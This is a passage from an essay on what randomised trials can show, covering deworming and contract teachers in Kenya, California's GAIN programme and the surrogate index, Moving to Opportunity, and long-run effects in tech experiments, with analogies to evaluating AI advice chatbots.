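When Davey and colleagues combined the two years in one statistical model, the evidence became very strong and the estimated effect was larger than in either year alone, though an average of the two should lie between them. They suspected that this came from the second group of schools, which were untreated in 1998 and treated in 1999. The combined model compares these schools with themselves a year earlier, and that comparison was not randomized. Attendance was falling in all three groups at the time, so the model has to separate the effect of the drugs from the general decline.

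Davey and colleagues also found large gaps in the records. Fieldworkers missed about a fifth of their planned school visits in 1999, and the number of observations at a school was related to its attendance in ways nobody could explain. Pupils and fieldworkers knew which schools had the programme. Davey and colleagues found no gain in height or weight, so they thought attendance might have risen because of the health lessons or because pupils felt looked after. They concluded that the study provided some evidence of better attendance, but with a high risk of bias.

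A reply on the website of J-PAL, a research centre for randomised trials at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected that the re-analysis had counted months before the drugs arrived as treated, and that splitting the data by year left each half too small to detect an effect. Davey and colleagues' own figures give some support to the first objection. When they moved the boundary between the years closer to the dates of treatment, the first-year regression estimate became significant and the second-year estimate lost significance. The second objection is right about statistical power, but it doesn't address the concern that the more powerful method is biased.

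Everyone in this exchange accepts that infections fell and that recorded attendance was higher in treated schools in both years. They disagree about whether chance and patchy records could explain the higher attendance. Kremer also had a stake in the wider argument. Hamory and colleagues disclose that he had been on the board of Deworm the World, which supports school deworming, and was working with the US aid agency, which also supports it.

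### Average effects across many trials

Cochrane, which pools the results of medical trials, has reviewed deworming several times. *A positive consequence of the COVID-19 pandemic*, a review of school health programmes, reports that Cochrane's 2015 and 2019 reviews found no average effect of mass treatment on nutrition or education, and neither did a review by the Campbell Collaboration. A rival meta-analysis drawn from the same pool of trials found a significant gain in weight. The two estimates are nearly the same, but only the rival's confidence interval excludes zero. Cochrane's 2019 estimate is a gain of 0.11 kg per child (−0.01 to 0.24), and the rival estimate is 0.13 kg (0.03 to 0.24).

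The average effect across all children will be small when many of them have no worms. *Should the WHO withdraw support for mass deworming?*, by the researchers behind the rival estimate, divides each trial's effect by the share of children infected and gets a weight gain of about 0.3 kg per infected child. This is the same calculation as dividing an intention-to-treat effect by uptake, and it relies on the same kind of assumption, that the drugs do nothing for uninfected children. Both sides agree that trials that treated only children with confirmed infections found large benefits.

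The Cochrane reviews don't directly contradict the Kenyan survey, because their trials mostly measured weight or school performance soon after treatment, while the survey measured adult incomes. They do weaken the explanation of how deworming could raise incomes. *The Case for Mass Treatment of Intestinal Helminths in Endemic Areas* cites other long-run evidence in favour of treatment. Ten years after the Kenyan programme, children who had been too young for it but lived in the same communities scored 0.2 to 0.3 SD higher on cognitive tests. That result comes from the same 75 schools, so any chance imbalance in how the researchers divided them would affect it too. Independent evidence comes from a randomised programme in Uganda, where children with more years of deworming scored 0.2 to 0.4 SD higher in literacy and numeracy seven or eight years later. Croke and Atun (2019), in *The long run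 impact of early childhood deworming on numeracy and literacy*, looked again at Ugandan children up to twelve years after treatment. Neither Ugandan study measured income.

### Acting on one uncertain estimate

GiveWell, an American charity evaluator that helped pay for the Kenyan follow-up, recommended deworming charities for years while assuming the true effect was probably far smaller than the estimate. The argument for recommending them depends on how cheap the programme is.

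Hamory and colleagues calculated that a gain of $7.99 a year, from the tenth year after treatment to the twenty-fifth, would give a 10% annual return on the full cost, including the extra teachers needed because pupils stayed in school longer. The estimated gain in earnings was $80, ten times as much. Their figures imply a cost of about $26 per pupil. They also imply that each extra dollar a year over that period is worth about $3.20 at the start, if a dollar loses 10% of its value for each year of waiting. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 20% chance that the gain is $80 and an 80% chance that it is zero:

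expected benefit = 0.2 × $80 × 3.2 = $51

expected net benefit = $51 − $26 = $25 per pupil

The programme breaks even if it has about a 10% chance of working, so a funder can be right to pay for it while thinking it will probably achieve nothing.

The choice between $80 and zero is crude, because the true gain could be anything in between. A better method combines the estimate with what the funder believed beforehand, and gives the estimate less weight the noisier it is. Suppose the funder expected no effect on average, with a standard deviation of $30 for how far the true effect might be from zero. The funder should then keep this share of the estimate:

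30² ÷ (30² + 76²) = 13%

The 76 is the standard error of the $80. A funder whose prior has a standard deviation of $30 would discount the gain to about $11 a year, still above $7.99. A slightly more sceptical funder, with a standard deviation of $20, would keep only 6% of the estimate, or about $5, and should spend the money elsewhere. The trial can't settle which funder is right, because both standard deviations are judgements about how much a few years of tablets could plausibly change someone's earnings twenty years later. The gain also depends on worm levels. Busia had just had severe floods, which probably raised infections, and in a district with a third of its worms the first funder's $11 might shrink to less than $4.

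In August 2022 GiveWell removed deworming from its list of top charities, which it now reserves for programmes it is more certain about. It did not rule out further grants. *Unjournal's evaluations of intergenerational child mortality*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the evidence for deworming as far more uncertain than that for other interventions, but argues that the fall in child deaths could be large enough to matter to funders.

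### Why one late finding stays open to dispute

*Deworming and Development* pointed out in 2009 that income gains of a fraction of a percent would repay the cost of the drugs, but that a randomised trial able to detect such small gains might be impossibly large. A trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effect about 2.8 times its standard error. To detect a gain of $7.99, the standard error in the Kenyan study would have to fall from $76 to under $3. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of schools, so the trial would need around 700 times as many schools, or more than 50,000, and the results would not arrive until the 2040s. An effect can therefore be worth paying for and still be too small for any realistic trial to detect. The same could easily be true of advice from a chatbot, which costs very little per person.

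No one can repeat the Kenyan trial itself either. It had only 75 schools, and if chance put a few unusually promising ones into the treatment group in 1998, the error would affect every later round, however many people the interviewers found. Further rounds make the estimate of what happened to these people more accurate, but they can't show what would have happened if the schools had been assigned differently.

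The Kenyan follow-up was possible because ICS had a list of pupils from before treatment, the researchers kept the same sample for two decades, and American government agencies and private foundations paid interviewers to look for people who had moved away. The researchers also put their data in a public archive, where critics can check it. AI companies could copy most of this. A company about to launch a debt adviser could randomly choose half of the people who had signed up, give them access a year early, and ask everyone for permission to check their credit records later. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so nobody can yet have followed its users for four years. In Kenya, the first estimates of adult earnings took ten years.

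The waiting list would be hard to copy in a trial of AI advice. Fewer than 5% of the control pupils in Busia got the drugs while they waited, but people waiting for one chatbot can open another the same day.

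## Contract teachers in Kenya: a result that did not survive a change of provider

Charities run many of the programmes that economists test in developing countries. If a trial goes well, the government may take the programme over and run it in thousands of places. A trial of contract teachers in Kenya directly tested whether the effect generalises to a government-run programme, by randomising whether a charity or the government ran it.

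### The reform and the trials behind it

Kenya abolished fees in government primary schools in 2003. By 2011 the Ministry of Education was 61,000 teachers short of its target of one for every 40 pupils, but it had stopped adding to the civil service. Only three in ten third-graders could read a story in English or do division from the second-grade syllabus. Regular teachers had permanent civil service jobs and were absent about 25% of the time.

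A contract teacher works for a fixed term, for less pay and without a civil servant's job security. Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, give three reasons why this might help pupils: schools can afford an extra teacher, they can keep only good teachers, and teachers who want their contracts renewed have a reason to work hard.

Two earlier trials had found that contract teachers raised test scores. In western Kenya, Duflo, Kremer and Pascaline Dupas found that pupils in a contract teacher's class scored 0.3 SD higher after 19 months. In the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman found a gain of about 0.15 SD across all the pupils in a school, most of whom the contract teacher probably didn't teach. After a rough adjustment for these differences, Bold and colleagues estimated that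 each pupil taught gained 0.19 SD a year in Kenya and 0.3 SD a year in India. In 2009 the Kenyan government announced that it would pay for contract teachers, and Bold and colleagues designed their trial to evaluate the pilot.

### Letting chance choose the provider

The researchers took 192 government schools with large classes from all eight provinces. They sorted the schools into groups of three similar ones and drew coloured balls from bags to decide which school in each group got what. One got no extra teacher, another got a teacher through the Ministry, and the third got a teacher through World Vision Kenya, the local branch of an international charity. The two providers used the same contracts and timetable. The teachers started in June 2010, and the researchers tested pupils in English and maths in 2009 and October 2011.

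| Effect on test scores in SD (95% interval) | Charity | Government | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without adjustment | 0.15 (−0.06 to 0.37) | 0.12 (−0.08 to 0.33) | 0.03 (−0.20 to 0.26) |
| Adjusted for each school's 2009 scores | 0.18 (0.01 to 0.36) | 0.02 (−0.16 to 0.20) | 0.16 (−0.02 to 0.35) |

Bold and colleagues prefer the adjusted figures, which show a gain of 0.18 SD under the charity and practically none under the government. Without the adjustment, the two providers look much alike. The adjustment matters because the government's schools happened to start ahead. In 2009 their pupils scored 0.14 SD above pupils in the control schools, while pupils in the charity's schools scored 0.04 SD above them. Two years later the government's schools had lost that lead.

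Chance can easily produce a starting gap of this size among 64 schools, but the researchers also looked for other explanations. Nobody outside the team had seen the 2009 scores when the researchers made the draw. They also checked whether any test question seemed to work differently for the two groups of schools. Eight of 91 did, compared with the four or five expected by chance, and the researchers did not think this was a concern. Adjusting for a known starting gap is reasonable, and comparing each school with itself in 2009 gave a slightly larger gap of 0.20 SD (0.01 to 0.38). The evidence that the government did worse than the charity is only moderately strong, and the trial can't rule out a gain of up to 0.20 SD under the government.

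### Why the government's teachers may have made less difference

Each provider hired a teacher in nearly nine out of ten of its schools. Class sizes fell by only about 10%, apparently because head teachers moved existing staff to other grades, so the pupils' gains under the charity probably came from the new teachers rather than from smaller classes. Bold and colleagues examined three possible explanations for the gap between the two providers' results.

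The first was the quality of the recruits. The government's teachers were better educated than the charity's, but two-thirds of them were friends or relatives of existing staff or committee members, compared with 37% of the charity's. Neither characteristic was clearly related to pupils' progress.

The charity's schools were also more likely to get a monitoring visit (96% against 85%). The government paid its teachers three months late on average, and the charity two. Each extra month of delay was associated with a gain about 0.06 SD smaller. If the delay caused the smaller gains, it would account for a third of the gap between the charity's results and the government's.

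The best-supported explanation is political. In October 2010, four months into the trial, the Ministry hired 18,000 contract teachers across the country without waiting for the results. The teachers' union sued and later called a national strike, and in September 2011 the government gave all 18,000 permanent jobs. The deal did not cover the teachers in the trial, but those working for the government may have expected the same treatment, which would have given them less reason to worry about their contracts. In interviews, 38% of the government's teachers said the union had represented their interests, compared with 15% of the charity's. Pupils' gains in the government's schools were 0.29 SD smaller where the teacher had contact with the union, and 0.26 SD smaller where one of the 18,000 worked in the same school. The charity's schools showed no such pattern. Bold and colleagues estimate that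 the political backlash accounts for about half of the gap.

The experiment randomized which provider a school got, but not which teachers met a union official. Teachers in badly run schools may have been more likely to go to the union, in which case the comparison has the selection bias that LaLonde warned about. The researchers describe these findings as tentative.

They also randomised whether the teacher earned $67 or $121 a month, whether the school or head office did the hiring, and whether the parents' committee was trained to supervise the teacher. The government's best combination was high pay, hiring by head office and a trained committee, and pupils in those schools scored 0.53 SD above the control group. Pupils under the combination most like the national programme, which left out the training, scored 0.25 SD below the control group. However, each of these results comes from only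 four schools, and an earlier, simpler analysis by the same researchers found no effect from any of the variations.

Bold and colleagues point out that the Kenyan government later ran a successful national deworming campaign, and they don't conclude that governments are bad at running programmes. Deworming tablets work regardless of what pupils think of the Ministry, but a short contract motivates a teacher only if she believes that her employer will enforce it.

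### What the average from one trial establishes

Deaton and Cartwright, in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, accept that trials are useful but argue that the public, and some researchers, trust them too much. They start from what a trial actually measures:

observed difference = average effect + chance imbalance in every other cause

The imbalance would average zero over repeated random draws, which is why statisticians call a trial unbiased, but it can be large in the one draw actually made. In Kenya, the researchers could see that the government's schools had started ahead and could adjust for that, but they could not adjust for imbalances in causes they had not recorded.

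Ravallion (2018), in *Should the Randomistas (Continue to) Rule?*, gives an extreme example of an unlucky draw. Researchers in Denmark randomly divided 860 elderly people into two groups and gave neither group any treatment for 18 months. The difference in death rates was so large that chance would produce one like it only three times in a thousand. With thousands of trials under way, some will have draws as unlucky as that.

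Confidence intervals usually allow for such luck, but Deaton and Cartwright show that they can mislead when a programme affects a few people very strongly. In their simulation, a programme has no effect on average because large gains for a few people offset small losses for everyone else. The usual test should wrongly detect an effect in 5% of trials, but it did so in 14% of trials with 25 people in each group, and in 6% with 500. Advice about money could easily have effects like this, since an investment tip might cost most people a little and make one person rich.

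Even a perfect estimate applies only to the people in the trial. The Kenyan schools all had more pupils per teacher than was typical of their province, and the charity and the Ministry had picked their districts partly for being close to the charity's offices. Deaton and Cartwright argue that to apply a result anywhere else, researchers need to know why the programme worked, and that most of this knowledge must come from other methods. The interviews about the union are an example of such methods.

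Guido Imbens places randomised experiments at the top of the hierarchy of evidence, although his reassessment of the job training data with Xu favours careful adjustment. He replied to Deaton and Cartwright that the common claim that the treatment causes any difference between the groups is little more than a simplification for exposition. This seems fair for specialists, who know to look at the confidence interval, but less so for a minister reading a summary.

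Banerjee and co-authors defend randomisation on different grounds. They argue that a researcher who only has to satisfy herself may do better by assigning people deliberately, using what she already knows about them. If she has to convince sceptics and the trial is large enough, she does better to randomise, because a sceptic can object to any assignment she chose herself. Deaton and Cartwright agree that randomisation helps to persuade a distrustful audience, which an AI company will have when it evaluates its own assistant.

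### Predicting the effect somewhere else

Suppose a Kenyan official in 2010 had wanted to know what contract teachers would achieve under the Ministry. She could have used a good trial of a charity's programme, or a weaker study that compared government schools that already had such teachers with government schools that didn't. Both would have been wrong to some extent:

error of the trial = difference in true effect between the two providers + luck

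error of the weaker study = selection bias + luck

In the adjusted Kenyan figures, the difference between providers was 0.16 SD. If luck played an equal part in both studies, the weaker one would have predicted better as long as its selection bias was smaller than 0.16 SD. Lant Pritchett and Justin Sandefur (a co-author of the Kenyan study) made this argument with data on microcredit, small loans to poor people. Ravallion reports that they found cases in which a trial from one place predicted the effect in another place less well than a non-randomised study did.

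Ravallion extends the argument to studies of the same place. Mean squared error, the usual measure of how far an estimate tends to fall from the truth, equals the bias squared plus the variance. In his hypothetical example, a trial has no bias and a variance of 2, so its mean squared error is 2. For the same money, a researcher can collect twice as much existing data, which halves the variance to 1 but brings a bias of 0.5, for a mean squared error of 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. The trial's estimate falls within one unit of the truth 52% of the time, compared with 62% for the biased study.

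The weakness of both arguments is that nobody knows the size of the bias beforehand. In both the job training data and the Facebook study, the bias left after adjustment was often larger than the effect. A local study with that much bias can't reliably predict a program's effect. An official choosing between the two kinds of evidence has to guess whether a change of provider would distort the estimate more than selection bias would. The Kenyan trial is one of the few that measured the effect of the provider.

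How much results usually vary between places is a question that researchers can answer with data. Eva Vivalt compiled impact estimates for the same programmes in different settings, and Ravallion takes the variation she found, even between types of evaluator, as a warning against generalising. Some of that variation is only luck, however. Rachael Meager estimated that luck in sampling accounted for 60% of the variation among seven microcredit trials, which leaves 40% for real differences. In an invented example, the estimates from different places have an SD of 0.10, so the true effects have an SD of

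0.10 × √0.4 = 0.06

If the average effect is 0.10 and the true effects follow a bell curve, the programme will do harm in about 6% of new places. With the same average and an SD of 0.20, it would do harm in about 31% of them. A funder who knows only the average can't tell which case applies.

Contract teachers seem to have had similar effects in Kenya and India. After the rough adjustment, the gain under the Kenyan charity was about 0.25 SD a year, between the figures for western Kenya and India. The tests and pupils differed, so the similarity could be partly a coincidence, but on these figures the effect carried over more easily from India to Kenya than from a charity to a ministry within Kenya.

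Supporters of trials have responded to doubts about whether results generalise by running more trials. Banerjee, Duflo and co-authors tested a combination of assets, cash and training for very poor households in Ethiopia, Ghana, Honduras, India, Pakistan and Peru, and found that the economic gains lasted at least three years after the households received the assets. They also ran a series of trials of a teaching method in India, which Bold and colleagues cite as the natural next step after their own study because it looked for policies that would help the method work at scale. Bold and colleagues make a similar point in response to critics who say that trials can't show whether a result will hold elsewhere. Their own trial randomised the provider, so it tested whether the result held when one important condition changed. Deaton acknowledges in *Randomization in the Tropics Revisited* that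 critics and supporters have learned from one another, at least to some extent.

### Which questions get a trial

Ravallion also objects to how researchers choose what to study. They used randomisation in 93% of published impact evaluations of health programmes in developing countries, but in fewer than a third of those on transport, energy or economic policy. At the World Bank, more than 80% of the impact evaluations that began between 2007 and 2010 used randomisation, compared with 19% of those that began before 2005. Trials suit programmes that go to particular people and have quick effects. Nobody can randomise a national economic reform, and if researchers study only what they can randomise, policymakers will know much more about textbooks than about railways. David McKenzie, who defends trials, has pointed out that they make up only about 10% of papers in development economics. Ravallion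 replies that he is concerned about their status as the best evidence, whatever their number.

The same could happen with AI advice. Evaluators will find it easiest to test advice when someone records the result within months, such as a missed loan payment. Advice on whether to have a child or leave a marriage will be much harder to test, even if far more depends on it.

A trial can also ask a useful question but come too late to inform the decision. In Kenya, the Ministry hired its 18,000 teachers a year before the researchers tested the pupils. The Center for Global Development's *Design Evaluations That Start from the Policy Questions and Decision Space* recommends that evaluators and officials agree beforehand what they will do about each possible result. In Botswana, officials and their partners had discussed the possibility of mixed results from an HIV awareness campaign. When the results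 were mixed, they readily agreed not to expand the campaign.

### The same AI model under another provider

Suppose a debt charity and a bank license the same AI model and give it the same instructions. The charity runs a trial and finds that its users miss fewer loan payments. The bank can't assume its customers will benefit as much. They may hide a missed payment from their lender's chatbot, or suspect that its recommendation to consolidate their debts serves the bank. The charity might also have a counsellor phone users a week later, which could contribute to its result. The model is the same in both places, as the teachers' contracts were in Kenya, but its advice depends on what people tell it, and the effect of that advice depends on whether they trust it enough to act.

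Other changes could matter just as much. People may ask shorter questions by voice than by keyboard, and so get advice based on fewer facts. A model may write worse Swahili than English, or apply England's debt law to a borrower in Nairobi. Volunteers paid by a researcher to chat for 20 minutes may be more patient than someone who has just received a letter from a bailiff. A new version of the model could matter too, even if nothing else is different.

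An evaluator could use the Kenyan design here, randomly assigning people to the charity's chatbot, the bank's chatbot or neither. The trial would have to be large. If the bank's version is half as effective as the charity's, the gap between them is half the charity's effect, and detecting that gap takes four times as many people as detecting the charity's effect. Bold and colleagues calculated that their trial could reliably detect an effect of about 0.26 SD for either provider, but the gap they found was smaller. An AI company with millions of users could run a much larger trial.

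It would also need more than one bank. The Kenyan trial had 64 schools for each provider, but its only providers were World Vision Kenya and Kenya's Ministry of Education, so it can't show how charities and governments compare in general. Likewise, a trial with 100,000 customers of one bank would give a precise estimate for that bank, but a trial with 5,000 customers at each of 20 banks would be more useful for predicting the effect at other banks.

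Even that design would miss effects that appear only when nearly everyone uses the service. The union might have ignored the 128 teaching jobs in the trial, but it went to court when there were 18,000. A chatbot that coaches a thousand tenants to bargain over rent may save them money because their landlords aren't expecting it. If every tenant in the city used the same arguments, landlords would soon learn to counter them, and the saving measured in the trial could disappear.

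## California's welfare-to-work programme: predicting late effects from early ones

A trial's result may not hold in later years, just as it may not hold for another provider. Officials and AI companies usually have to decide within months, so they rely on early measures and assume that the later results will follow. Researchers can check that assumption with California's Greater Avenues for Independence programme (GAIN), whose participants were followed for nine years. Economists have since used the records to test the surrogate index, a method of predicting a late effect from several early ones.

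### Nine years of employment records

GAIN helped welfare recipients find work. MDRC, which had also run the job training trial that LaLonde studied, randomised access to the programme in six counties in the late 1980s. In Riverside County it assigned 4,405 people to GAIN and 1,040 to a control group that could not use the programme's services. Riverside's staff encouraged people to take any job they could find, while other counties put more weight on education and training. According to Social Programs That Work's *Riverside GAIN Program*, about a third of participants faced an enforcement process in their first year for not complying, and 6% eventually lost some of their benefits. The programme cost about $3,000 per participant in 1994 dollars, and the government saved more than that.

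The researchers took employment and earnings from the state's unemployment insurance records, so they didn't have to track people down as the Kenyan interviewers did. Over 36 quarters, the programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points (95% interval 4.0 to 8.8) and earnings by an average of $249 a quarter. The gain in employment averaged 11.7 points over the first six quarters but only about 3 points over the last eighteen. An evaluator who measured the effect after 18 months and assumed it would last would have estimated nearly twice the actual 36-quarter average.

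### How the surrogate index works

Several early outcomes together may predict a late effect quite well, though any one of them can mislead. Medical researchers have long used surrogate outcomes, such as tumour size in place of survival. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine several surrogates using two sets of data. The first comes from the new trial, which has only early outcomes so far. The second comes from older records of both early and late outcomes, for people who need not have taken part in any trial.

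1. In the older records, estimate the average long-run outcome (Y) of people with each combination of early outcomes (S) and background characteristics (X). In symbols this is h(s,x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x], where E means the average and the bar means "among people with". The function h is the surrogate index.
2. Calculate h for everyone in the new trial from that person's own early outcomes and characteristics.
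3. Average h in the treatment group and in the control group, and subtract.

In an invented example, a charity runs a trial of a job-search coach and wants to know how much of the next nine years people will spend in work. Its early measure is whether a person has a job after 18 months. The only background characteristic it records is whether the person worked in the year before the trial. Half the people in each group had worked that year.

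| Invented figures | Older records: share of nine years in work, if employed at 18 months | Older records: the same, if not employed at 18 months | New trial: employed at 18 months, with coach | New trial: the same, without coach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked in the year before | 60% | 30% | 70% | 60% |
| Did not work in the year before | 40% | 10% | 50% | 30% |

with coach: ½ × (0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 30) + ½ × (0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 10) = 38%

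without coach: ½ × (0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 30) + ½ × (0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 10) = 33.5%

The coach raised employment at 18 months by 15 percentage points. In the older records, people with a job at 18 months spent 30 percentage points more of the nine years in work than similar people without one. The predicted effect on the share of the nine years spent in work is therefore 15 × 0.3 = 4.5 percentage points.

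The calculation is valid if three assumptions hold. The first is that assignment was random, or that adjusting for background characteristics removes selection bias just as well, so that the 15 points are an effect of the coach.

The second assumption, called surrogacy, is that the programme affects the late outcome only through the early measures. Suppose the coach also taught people how to keep a job, which added 2 points of working time for everyone, whether or not they were employed at 18 months. The true effect would be 6.5 points, but the index would still give 4.5.

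The third is comparability: early and late outcomes must be linked in the same way in the older records and the new trial. If a recession had made jobs so insecure that having one at 18 months added only 10 points of working time, the true effect would be 1.5. But a uniform change would not bias the estimate. If everyone in the new trial worked 5 points less than people with the same record used to, the 5 points would cancel out when the charity subtracted one group's result from the other's.

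The proof follows the same order. The average outcome in either group is the average of E[Y | S, X, group] over its members. Surrogacy lets the researcher drop "group", since people with the same S and X have the same expected outcome in both groups. Comparability then lets her take that expected outcome from the older records, which gives h. Athey and colleagues show that researchers cannot tell from the two datasets whether the assumptions are true, because neither dataset contains both the treatment and the late outcome.

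### The test in Riverside

To test the method, Athey and colleagues copied LaLonde's approach. They set aside the late outcomes in Riverside and tried to predict them. In place of older records, they used records of 13,725 people from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, ignoring who had been in the programme. The early measures were employment, earnings and welfare receipt in each quarter.

| Quarters of early data | Average effect on employment so far | Nine-year effect predicted by the index |
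|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |
| 24 | 8.5 points | 6.4 points |

With six quarters of data, the index came within 0.3 percentage points of the true employment effect of 6.4 points, and it predicted an earnings gain of $239 a quarter when the true gain was $249. Its standard error for employment was 0.6 points. The paper gives the standard error of the nine-year estimate as 1.2 points in one place and 1.0 in another, and the 35% reduction reported in the abstract seems to be relative to the second figure. Reducing the standard error by 35% would otherwise take about 2.4 times as many participants. The index is more precise than the real outcome because it leaves out the later ups and downs in people's working lives that their early records could not have predicted. But if surrogacy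 fails because the programme has effects that bypass the early measures, the confidence interval will be narrow and centred on the wrong value.

The match is impressive, but an official could not have made this prediction in 1990. The four counties ran their trials at about the same time, so the other counties had no nine-year outcomes when Riverside had six quarters of data. A real forecast would have needed records from the early 1980s or before, when the labour market and the welfare rules may have been different. The official also would not have known to wait for six quarters. The prediction after three quarters was a third too low, but nobody could have seen that before the actual outcome was known.

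Athey and colleagues also used the hidden outcomes to test the assumptions. People in the programme and the control group who had the same records for the first six quarters went on to work about the same amount, as surrogacy requires. When they were matched on the first quarter alone, a gap of 5.2 points remained, so most of the programme's effect had yet to appear in the records. Comparability failed the test. Over the nine years, people in Riverside worked 1.1 points less than people elsewhere with the same six-quarter record, a gap too large to be chance. The index could still be right, because a gap that is the same for everyone cancels out. But the test measures only the average gap, so it cannot show whether the gap was the same for people who found work early as for those who did not.

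The estimate depends heavily on the assumptions. Without surrogacy, the same six quarters of data are consistent with any effect from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4. Without comparability, the range is from a loss of 7.6 to a gain of 19.4. Athey and colleagues therefore propose a public library of surrogate indices that have matched long-run results in several trials, so that future evaluators could choose one with a record. *The Surrogate Index* supplies one entry. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (2026) reused the GAIN records and found that estimates from a version of the index came closer to the true effect as the researchers added more kinds of data and went from 16 quarters to 32, though 32 quarters already covers eight of the study's nine years.

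### Early leads that fade and gains that come late

Riverside became well known for having the largest effects on earnings of any GAIN county. *The Long-Term Gains from GAIN* (Hotz, Imbens and Klerman, 2000) found that the advantage of the counties that stressed quick job placement disappeared in later years. MDRC had not assigned people to counties at random, so Hotz and colleagues had to adjust for differences between the counties' populations, which carries the risks that the job training studies showed. But the pattern is easy to explain, because a person who takes the first job available earns money straight away, while a person in a classroom earns nothing until the course ends.

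Athey and colleagues report that a single index accurately predicted the long-run differences between the counties. The method did not work for Job Corps, a large American training programme for disadvantaged young people that was evaluated in a randomised trial. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) finds that the standard index substantially underestimated the programme's effect on earnings and employment in the fourth year. Job Corps lowered earnings at first because participants were training instead of working. In ordinary records, low earnings at 19 often reflect problems that will still hold a person back at 23, such as weak skills or poor health. An index built from those records therefore predicts low later earnings even for someone who earned little because she was learning a trade.

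Some effects of Moving to Opportunity took even longer to appear. Between 1994 and 1998, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development enrolled 4,604 families living in public housing in poor areas of five cities. It randomly offered some of them a voucher to rent in a neighbourhood with a poverty rate below 10%, others an ordinary housing voucher, and the rest no voucher. Early studies found that parents offered vouchers were healthier, happier and safer, but that neither they nor their older children earned more. Chetty, Hendren and Katz (2016), in *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children*, linked the families to tax returns up to 2012, when many of the younger children were in their twenties.

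| Effect of the low-poverty voucher offer on yearly income | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Children under 13 when the draw took place | +$1,624 |
| Children aged 13 to 18 | −$967 (not clearly different from zero) |

Of the families of the younger children, 48% used the voucher, so the estimated effect on those who moved was $3,477, or 31% of the control group's average income. The offer also raised the share of these children who went to college at 18 to 20 from 16.5% to 19%. Chetty and colleagues also confirm the earlier results that parents did not earn more and that there is no effect when all the children are pooled and the data stop at 2008. The early studies were right about the people whose earnings they could measure, but the children who gained most were eight years old on average at the start and had no earnings yet, and no index based on their parents' pay could have predicted theirs.

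Chetty and colleagues split the sample by age, so chance could have produced their result. But they had specified the hypothesis beforehand, after a non-randomised study of more than five million families suggested that children gain more the younger they move. They also shuffled the treatment labels to see how often chance alone would produce effects as large as those for the younger children, allowing for all the subgroups that researchers had examined. Effects that large appeared less than 1% of the time. Together, these are fairly strong evidence that the gain is real, though they cannot separate the benefit of more years in a better area from the harm of uprooting a teenager.

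The paper's best-known figure is also a prediction from early data. Chetty and colleagues estimate that moving a child at about age eight adds $302,000 to lifetime earnings, worth $99,000 at the time of the move. They observed incomes only in the mid-twenties, so the estimate depends on the gain lasting for decades. In Riverside, the employment gain shrank by more than half within nine years.

Tennessee's pre-kindergarten programme for four-year-olds from low-income families offered places by lottery at sites that had more applicants than places. The children who attended started school ahead, but according to The Hechinger Report, their lead faded by the end of kindergarten and had become a slight deficit by the end of third grade. *Effects of a Statewide Prekindergarten Program on Children's Achievement and Behavior* (Durkin, Lipsey and colleagues, 2022) followed 2,990 of the applicants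 through sixth grade. The children who had won places scored lower on state tests from third grade onwards, and the gap was widest in sixth grade. They also had worse attendance and more disciplinary offences.

Five-year-olds who know more letters usually do better at school later, partly because their parents read to them and will go on doing so. A class can teach a child letters without changing what happens at home. An index built from ordinary school records would therefore have predicted a lasting benefit from the early scores, while one built at the end of kindergarten, when the scores were level, would have predicted no effect. Neither would have predicted harm, and any effect the programme had on children's behaviour would not have shown up in the test scores.

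A third of the children who missed out went to other pre-schools, according to Chalkbeat's *Students who were part of Tennessee pre-K program continue to trail peers*, so the trial compares the state's programme with a mixture of care at home and other pre-schools. The first findings helped bring about a 2016 state law to raise the programme's quality, so today's classes may have different effects from those in the trial.

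### What technology companies have learned

Large online platforms each run at least 10,000 randomised experiments a year. Most last two weeks or less, but the platforms care about what users will do many months later. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 specialists from 15 platforms and four universities agreed on at a workshop. Most thought that effects seldom change sign between the short and long run. In a review of 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision at two weeks on whether to launch a feature matched the decision at two months in 95% of cases. The specialists also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, the short-run value of the same measure.

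This is less reassuring for advice than it seems. Two months is still short, and agreement about whether to launch is a lower bar than an accurate estimate of the effect. The workshop also identified exceptions, and changes to the quality of content were among them:

- Facebook removed some of the penalties for poor-quality content, such as clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users. After one month the number of posts they saw was up by about 0.4%, and they were more active on most measures. After two years they were less active than other users.
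- YouTube lowered the ranking of videos that it classed as trashy. Watch time fell by 0.5% in three weeks, and after three months it was higher than in the comparison group.
- Facebook sent a group of users only the notifications that were relevant to them. They spent less time on the site at first and more after a year.

In each case, users took time to learn whether the service was worth using. They would probably need longer to learn whether a chatbot's advice on pensions was good.

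A company that has run many experiments can use them to estimate the link between early and late effects. Specialists prefer this to using ordinary user records, in which people with more free time are more active both early and late. But a simple comparison across experiments can find a link where none exists. If chance puts a few more enthusiasts into the treatment group, both its early clicks and its later visits will be higher. If a company shuffled the treatment and control labels in all its experiments, so that no treatment had any effect, the measured "effects" on clicks and visits would still rise and fall together. One remedy is to split each experiment's users in half at random and take the early effect from one half and the late effect from the other, so that the same chance imbalance cannot influence both.

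Even a link between early and late effects that was found in experiments can stop holding once a company acts on it. One participant described a company finding that people who were active on day 7 were also active on day 60. If the company then sends everyone a notification every seven days, activity on day 7 will rise for a reason unrelated to activity on day 60.

Some companies have had more success with an index. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) describes an experiment in which index estimates made after the first month were indistinguishable from the effect on revenue over 18 months. Using the index to choose which customers to treat gave results similar to choosing by the true 18-month revenue, though Sigerson and colleagues note that the comparison had little statistical power. Choosing by revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably improve on what the company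 was already doing.

### Early measures of AI advice

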